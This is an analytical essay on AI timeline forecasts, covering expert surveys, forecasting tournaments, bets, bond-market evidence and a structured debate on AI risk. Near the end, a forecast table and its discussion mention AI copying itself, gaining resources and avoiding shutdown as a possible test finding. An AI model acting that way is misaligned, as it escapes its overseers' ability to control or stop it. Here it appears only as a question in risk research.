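*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a recent posting of survey results that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected in 2012 and 2013 from four groups, including the 100 most-cited AI authors. The median answers were a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. It had not arrived by 2022, but someone who gave it a 10% chance should have expected that, so the years since the survey have settled little about whether these forecasts were right.

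Individuals who named early dates are easier to catch out. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel reviewed old predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by then thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel wanted to show that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He regarded two predictions as clear failures:

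- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

Other examples were more debatable. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that could rewrite its own code and transform the world without much computing power. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hanson's record from that debate is flawed too, since he praised Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by typing in facts. Garfinkel calls Cyc a clear dead end.

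Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Many commenters still objected. One pointed out that about half the examples were more than 15 years old, that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and that the 2001 forecast came with the words "only a guess". Another replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from one's record. An old mistake should still count, but for less, because a person who has learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

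The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection, that people with spotless records have mostly never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought his main value was showing others which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker and having trustworthy probabilities are separate things, and that it matters whether a risk is 5% or 99%. Garfinkel's distinction seems right for timelines, because a timeline forecast is just a set of probabilities.

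A list of failed forecasts can show that someone is sometimes confidently wrong, but not how often. Yudkowsky has also done comparatively well. According to a comment under *AI achieves silver-medal standard*, in early 2022 he gave AI a chance of more than 16% of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave it 8%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Neither man expected this, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. He has since made few other forecasts that can be scored because, as he explains in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he thinks that naming years does harm and that his stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions.

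### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar survey from 2019. The median date for AI that outperforms people at every task, or nearly every task, was 2058 in the 2016 survey, by Zhang and colleagues' calculation, and 2060 in both the 2019 and 2022 surveys. In the 2023 survey, it was 13 years earlier, at 2047.

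Zhang and colleagues also went back to people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. When they were surveyed again, a few months before GPT-3 came out, the group's combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076. A group that small could have moved by chance, but the results showed no sign that these researchers expected AGI sooner.

The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of the wording experiment asked people for the probability that AI would reach human level within a given number of years. The other half gave a probability and asked for the number of years. Zhang and colleagues found that timelines were 57% shorter when people supplied the years. Someone whose answer implied a wait of 50 years under the first wording would say about 21 under the second. Both wordings are meant to measure the same belief, so a median of 2047 or 2060 is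 much less precise than it looks.

How the questions were asked may also explain part of the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey between the forecasts for AI that beats people at every task and for the automation of every occupation. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points to two differences between the questions besides their definitions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to think about automating several particular ones. Thinking about particular jobs may make people notice obstacles, much as students did when they had to apply their past record to a new exercise.

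The surveys also covered nearer milestones. Researchers gave dates for 32 of them in 2016, and some have since resolved. After ChatGPT launched, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that the experts had on the whole got the pace "just right". Some dates changed a lot between surveys. The year by which researchers gave even odds of an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 one.

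The researchers' worst miss so far is in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. When more than 1,000 researchers answered the question again in December 2024, their median was about 2054, according to Todd, which is a slightly longer wait than in 2023.

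In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) notes that the big news in the middle of 2025 was that AI could match the world's best high-school students. Todd lists two results that came less than two years later: OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Researchers whose median forecast was 2054 could still have thought a solution by 2026 was possible. If they thought the chance of a solution was the same each year until it came, a median wait of 30 years implies a chance of about 5% in the first two. That is still a bad forecast, with a Brier score of about 0.9. Todd's forecast was no better, at a 7% chance by December 2027.

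### The persuasion tournament

The most careful scoring of AI forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found. In 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts. Over four months they worked through four stages, first alone and later in teams, so that the organisers could see whether people with opposing views would persuade one another.

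The tournament had 172 questions on subjects from pandemics to nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 to resolve. On four of the AI questions, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event, which simplifies the three questions about test scores.

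| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Their Brier score | Experts' probability | Their Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
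| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Both groups did worse than that, though the experts' errors were smaller.

Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts did better on AI but worse on other topics. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. The AI experts may have known something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, or experts may generally expect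 fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field where it occurred.

No individual group beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend in a straight line. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot and seemed to do slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

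Other forecasts from those years missed in the same direction. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, co-drafted by the journalist Kelsey Piper, evidence suggested that language models surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023. An analyst at Open Philanthropy checked a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered prize money, and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

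### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, some forecasters were predicting AI progress more accurately. The forecasting group Sage ran an online survey asking people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, people expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

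The FrontierMath forecast is impressive, but some respondents may have answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The announcement raised the best score from 2% to 24%, which made the forecasting question much easier.

One participant, writing on Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which is the opposite of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

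Some forecasters still underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that regularly asks the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the institute's experts gave even odds that AI would reach 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% by the end of 2026. Sage's respondents had correctly forecast a higher score for the end of 2025. AI reached 94% by September 2026.

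Todd had often forecast a pace midway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. If AI keeps doubling its score, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. AI that gains two points on a test one year can therefore be close to a perfect score a few years later. Someone who expects two more points each year will be badly wrong even if the underlying pace never changes.

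The panel's next forecasts of time horizons also seem to split the difference, or to move even less than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

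Those forecasts roughly match the old trend, in which the length doubles every seven months and would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December. At the more recent pace of doubling every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

### Todd's ranking

Todd's October 2026 comparison found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

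The 2022 tournament results support the order of the first two groups on AI, but the gap between them may have closed. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Superforecasters also changed their minds more. Participants twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters who started with low expectations seem to have updated on the evidence, as good forecasters should.

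The verdict on company leaders is harder to check. They rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can give them a Brier score, and "six to 18 months" is a wide range. If developments always take two or three times as long as a leader predicts, someone who knows that factor can adjust the predictions. But the factor may be larger for AGI than for the next coding model, and nobody can measure it yet.

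The scenario in *AI 2027* has held up well for one that predicted such rapid progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same authors, estimates that as of August 2026 events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. However, the authors were judging their own forecast, and a single ratio averages over things that moved at very different speeds. Revenue, for example, was well ahead of the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

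Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

Forecasters did much better on the wider economy, because most of them, including Todd, correctly expected that AI wouldn't have a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

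The "almost everyone" in Todd's headline is slightly overstated. Sage's respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025, and nearly everybody was right about jobs and growth. But when forecasts of AI's abilities or revenue after 2022 were far off, they were almost always too low.

### The panel's dates for AGI

In the same LEAP survey, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when that would happen, assuming it does.

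The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen this century and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts on the panel gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Removing that assumption makes the dates later. Multiplying each figure by 0.8, the probability of AGI before 2100, gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the unconditional median near 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers. It still shows that the typical expert on the panel isn't confident that AGI will come soon but considers AGI in the 2030s a serious possibility.

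Answers to questions about what a panel will agree on can easily be misread. In an earlier LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would later say that a given scenario had come true, and presented the answers as the scenario's probability. But someone who answers 25% may think there is a one-in-four chance that everyone will agree the scenario happened, or may be sure that the result will be ambiguous and that a quarter of the panel will choose it. Titotal, who had previously criticised the *AI 2027* model in detail, explained the error, and a commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for the correction. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking about a majority, although the result still depends on what panellists will think as well as on what AI can do.

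All of these answers date from the spring, before the major mathematical proofs of the autumn and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The dates forecast in the next round will probably be earlier.

### How much does a good record prove?

Forecasters who were right about benchmarks are not necessarily right about AGI. Even if the panel's FrontierMath forecast was several years too late, that doesn't show that its AGI forecast is decades too late. Todd, for example, could correct his mistake about doubling benchmark scores without changing his date for AGI.

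The resolved questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on whether language models would improve quickly. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the ratio would be only 8.6% to 2.3%, or a little under 4 to 1. The actual ratio is somewhere in between, and probably much closer to 4 to 1.

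The same goes for the superforecasters' poor results. If the four results were independent, their forecasts gave the combination a 1 in 32,000 chance, which would mean that their view of AI was hopeless. If the results were strongly correlated, the chance was more like 1 in 43. People who make a lot of forecasts will sometimes see something that unlikely happen.

The track record also reflects only one of the ways events could have gone. Early in 2025, a reasonable person could think that the faster pace would continue or that it would fade. It continued, and everyone who had hedged predicted too slow a pace on a dozen questions. If it had faded, the same people would look prudent and the enthusiasts foolish. Forecasters can show skill at spotting such turning points only by getting several right, and there have been perhaps two or three since 2020.

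People tend to remember the forecasters who turned out to be right. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But if 100 prominent people each make a bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will be right, and it is almost certain that at least one will. People then quote the successful ones. This problem affects most of the records of company leaders and famous sceptics, but not the tournament or LEAP, which recorded everyone's forecasts beforehand.

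Still, some successes bear directly on the argument for short timelines. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. That makes benchmark scores better evidence of real ability than many people thought, at least where answers are easy to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether such gains will carry over to other fields, and that most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

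Revenue is evidence about a different step in the case for short timelines. It shows that customers find AI useful, and it pays for larger training runs, which weakens the argument that the money for scaling will run out around 2028. But $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world's economic output, so a technology can earn that much and still be very far from causing an industrial revolution.

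The lack of any large effect on GDP or jobs is even weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because most people who expect AGI in 2030 didn't predict a visible effect by 2026, and neither did people who expect it in 2060.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on resolved questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The test concerned risk rather than timelines, and it used only 38 questions, most of them not about AI. Still, it gives no support to the idea that accuracy over the last three years shows who is right about the distant future.

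More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their Brier scores will be nearly identical if he hasn't (0.0001 and 0.0081) and very poor if he has (0.98 and 0.83).

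## Can bets, markets and structured debate test a forecast before its date?

Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive often also disagree about something that should happen sooner, and they can bet on that. Researchers can also look at how investors have already bet, or have the two sides debate and see whether anyone changes their mind.

### The 2022 bet

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Its author saw a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI forecasters, thought this was greatly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* lists seven milestones and predicts that AI will reach at most one of them:

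- more than 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam benchmark
- more than 90% on the MATH benchmark, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run using more than 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion worth of computing hardware
- a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed
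- a self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Anyone who disagreed could bet that AI would reach at least two milestones by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one. Those taking the 2030 bet would risk $3 to win $1, so they needed to be more than 75% sure they would win. Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 for 2030.

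Some readers objected that these odds didn't contradict the original post, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can consistently turn down a bet that requires 75% confidence in something else. Barnett answered that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who took the post seriously should have thought them very likely. But the post's author, who had by then retracted it, was imagining AI that was brilliant at writing software and not much better than existing systems at understanding the physical world, so it might never wash dishes.

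A few months later, AI scores on the MATH benchmark rose sharply. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many were routine, and lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. By November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out and almost three years before the first deadline. Besiroglu conceded that December.

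Barnett criticized his own milestones in his retrospective. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and the cost of training runs was already on course to reach $1 billion. Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the Tesla target was lower than he had thought. He stood by his doubts about the robot. About three years after the offer, AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones but neither of the two that involved the physical world.

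One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the fire-alarm post's dates, but he refused. His median for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047. He saw many possible delays between the two, such as regulation and war.

His refusal was reasonable, because the bet could provide much stronger evidence against short timelines than for them. Suppose that AI would reach two milestones in time in 95% of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2030, and in 60% of the worlds where it doesn't. Someone who starts at 10% for AGI by 2030 should then rise to only 15% after Barnett loses. If he had won, they should have dropped to a little over 1%. Doing well on benchmarks is close to a requirement for AGI, but AI could also do well on them without AGI arriving by 2030.

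### Betting on AGI itself

Someone who expects AGI soon may gain little from winning a direct bet on it. If AGI kills everyone, nobody can collect, and if it makes everyone rich, an extra $1,000 is hardly worth having.

The usual solution is to pay in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. This amounts to a loan that the borrower expects never to have to repay. If p is the borrower's probability that money will be worthless by the repayment date, i the ordinary interest rate and T the number of years, the borrower gains on average as long as

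repayment < loan × (1 + i)^T / (1 − p).

At 5% interest over eight years, someone who puts p at 50% should be willing to repay up to $2,955 on a $1,000 loan. A lender who puts p at 2% needs at least $1,508. Both would consider any repayment between those amounts a good deal.

But a commenter asked why the believer wouldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. A bank that doesn't expect the end of the world would want only about $1,480 back. So for small sums, the main reason to make such a bet is to show that you mean what you say. Helm-Burger gave much the same reason for not worrying about advance payment, and added that he was betting on frightening progress by 2030 rather than the end of the world.

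Bets on milestones avoid the problem of worthless money because the milestones should come while money still matters, but their terms are harder to write than they look. Barnett made a mistake with the inflation adjustment in the training-cost milestone, and concluded that good timeline bets are "really, really hard" to make. One person willing to bet on 2030 wanted the bet cancelled if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another reader asked whether the months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4 before releasing it already counted as a slowdown.

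Another reader wondered whether the small number of takers showed that people with short timelines didn't really believe in them. It is weak evidence of that, because even someone certain of winning the 2030 bet would earn less than 4% a year on the money they set aside, and could have expected more from an index fund.

### What interest rates should show

Investors make bets like Caplan's whenever they buy a long-term bond, since they hand over money now and the repayment may be worth little if AI has transformed or ended the world. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this to argue that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within about 30 years. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors collectively know.) People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who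 expect to be dead. Borrowers would therefore have to offer higher real (after-inflation) interest rates to persuade anyone to save. But real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly wrong.

A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = δ + θg.

Here δ is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ is how much people dislike consumption that varies from year to year. If δ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

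Investors aren't certain, though, and putting average expected growth into the formula greatly exaggerates the effect. Suppose they assign probability p to AI making money nearly worthless, through abundance or extinction, before a bond pays out. The bond is then worth 1 − p times as much as before, and its annual yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/T, where T is the number of years until it pays out.

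| Chance that money is nearly worthless when the bond pays | Rise in 10-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

If investors are confident that AGI will arrive soon and change the world quickly, the effect should therefore be clear in ten-year yields. If they give it only a 10% chance, the effect could easily be hard to distinguish from other influences on interest rates. The effect could also be hard to detect if they confidently expect AGI in nine years but think it will change the economy slowly, because the bond would mature before much had changed.

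The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the argument because "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI mainly invents new things worth buying, such as cures for ageing, people might save more to afford them. Uncertainty about the future can also make people save more, and more saving pushes rates down. A reader of the original essay doubted that people who think catastrophe is likely would spend much more, since they might instead plan for the futures in which they survive.

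Other models imply even higher rates. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to be wealthy before transformative AI arrives, and this pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough.

A few people with short timelines can't move the bond market much, even if they are right. They could borrow heavily or bet against long-term bonds, but only as far as their own wealth and credit allow. They would make a useful profit only if other investors came to agree with them some time before AGI arrived, because money made at the last minute would come too late to enjoy. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that most investors aren't confident that timelines are short, but much weaker evidence that those investors have studied the arguments and rejected them.

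### Bond yields around model releases

More recently, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested whether investors react to news about AI. They studied American government bonds around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The paper's latest version, from July 2026, covers releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Under the formula, yields should have risen if each new model made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

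Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier. The change around the other 13 was smaller and not statistically significant.

The evidence that releases affect yields at all is moderate. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and a correction for the number of bonds tested, a pattern as extreme as the one they found would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%. A stricter test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gives 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one.

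The fall is even harder to interpret. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about twice that. Taken literally, the first estimate implies that 30 releases cut expected growth by about 1.5 points a year. That is most of America's normal growth, and it's hard to believe that three years of better AI made investors so pessimistic.

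Other explanations for lower yields are consistent with faster growth. Gains from AI may go mostly to people who own shares, or to wealthy people who save a lot and want safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point to the government's finances. Official figures imply that if productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

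The effect on yields also seems to depend on the type of model. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the same method and finds that yields fall when companies release models whose weights they keep private but rise when they release models that anyone can download. A theory in which better AI always moves yields in the same direction can't explain both results.

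Investors in AI companies seem more optimistic. Wachter and Wachter, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, argue that technology companies' spending on AI makes sense only if people expect high, though very uncertain, economic growth. Sarma and colleagues also consider this investment a useful signal, because investors have their own money at stake. But the investment can be very profitable without AGI. Markets therefore provide evidence that most investors don't expect the world to change completely within ten years, but we can't yet use them to tell whether AGI is more likely in 2032 or 2050.

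### Eight weeks of argument

Structured debate can reveal the reasons behind forecasts, which market prices don't show. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, following the 2022 persuasion tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed either side's views.

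For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly through contacts at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side.

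The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six participants in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4.

The study was about AI risk, but it also found a disagreement about timelines. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group gave a 43% chance that economic growth would pass 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration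 on AI risk*, a reader asked whether that question would count a world in which people simply defer to AI advisers who serve them well, so the 405-year gap may partly reflect different readings of the question. Still, the study shows that people who agree AI will become very capable can disagree widely about how soon the world will look different.

### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a bigger question. In a debate, the most useful cruxes resolve soon and bring the two sides closer together.

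Suppose Ann gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and Ben gives 10%. They consider whether AI will be running whole research projects without help by 2028. Ann thinks this is 80% likely, and would move to 70% on AGI if it happened and 20% if it didn't. Ben thinks it is 20% likely, and would move to 34% if it happened and 4% if it didn't. They are 50 points apart now, but would be 36 points apart if it happened and 16 if it didn't. If both had been sure it would happen, the question would have been useless, because seeing it happen would not have changed either forecast.

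The collaboration's participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes and made forecasts on the best few dozen. The table gives the median answers for some that resolve by 2030. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
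| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
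| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If so, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold. If not, the concerned group would worry a little less. But both sides already expected it not to happen, so the answer would probably shrink the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

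A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. This limit should matter less in timeline disputes, since few people put the chance of AGI within ten years as low as 0.1%.

Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, but in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Neither group had expected such a result to change its view of the risk much, so the proof could surprise both and still leave them as far apart as before.

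For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning AI safety researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence. Relying on peers in this way is sensible if they have looked at the evidence themselves. But if each member waits for the others to change their minds, the group could be slow to respond to evidence that most of its members have noticed.

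### Why didn't they converge?

Perhaps the two sides hadn't understood each other. A good check is to have each person state the opposing view until an opponent agrees the statement is accurate. The collaboration used a weaker version of this test. Participants summarised each other's views on the calls, and in a survey at the end they listed the best arguments on both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues found the summaries mostly matched what the other side had written. But nobody asked participants during the project whether they felt understood, and some said the other side was still getting their arguments wrong.

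The groups also began from different assumptions, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought first of the large animals that died out when humans arrived, and was more willing to follow a long argument. The same difference appears in the debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, who understood each other well but still disagreed strongly. People can rationally disagree about the same evidence if they start with different probabilities or trust different kinds of reasoning.

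The organisers had also picked people for disagreeing strongly, so the result is a poor guide to how the average person would respond. Even among scientists, complete changes of mind are rare. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists can often run an experiment together, whereas the people the organisers picked had to wait until 2030 for most of their evidence.

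The failure to converge shows that neither confident forecasters nor sceptics can assume the other side just hasn't heard good arguments against its view. It doesn't show that either side is wrong or unreasonable. Agreement wouldn't have settled who was right either, because people who spend eight weeks together may move closer just to get along.

Sarma and colleagues argue that policymakers need a consensus less than they need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. A debate about timelines could provide this information if each side recorded what it expects in the next year or two, and how far each result would move its date for AGI. Later, anyone could check whether the predictions were right and whether the forecasters had changed their minds by as much as they said they would.

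## How should the two views be combined and acted on?

Someone who finds an inside-view argument plausible, but isn't sure it works, can give it partial weight instead of accepting or ignoring it.

Suppose a model of AI progress gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2036, and a reader thinks it is 50% likely that the model is basically right. If it is wrong, the reader would fall back on an outside view that gives 10%. Their forecast should be

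0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

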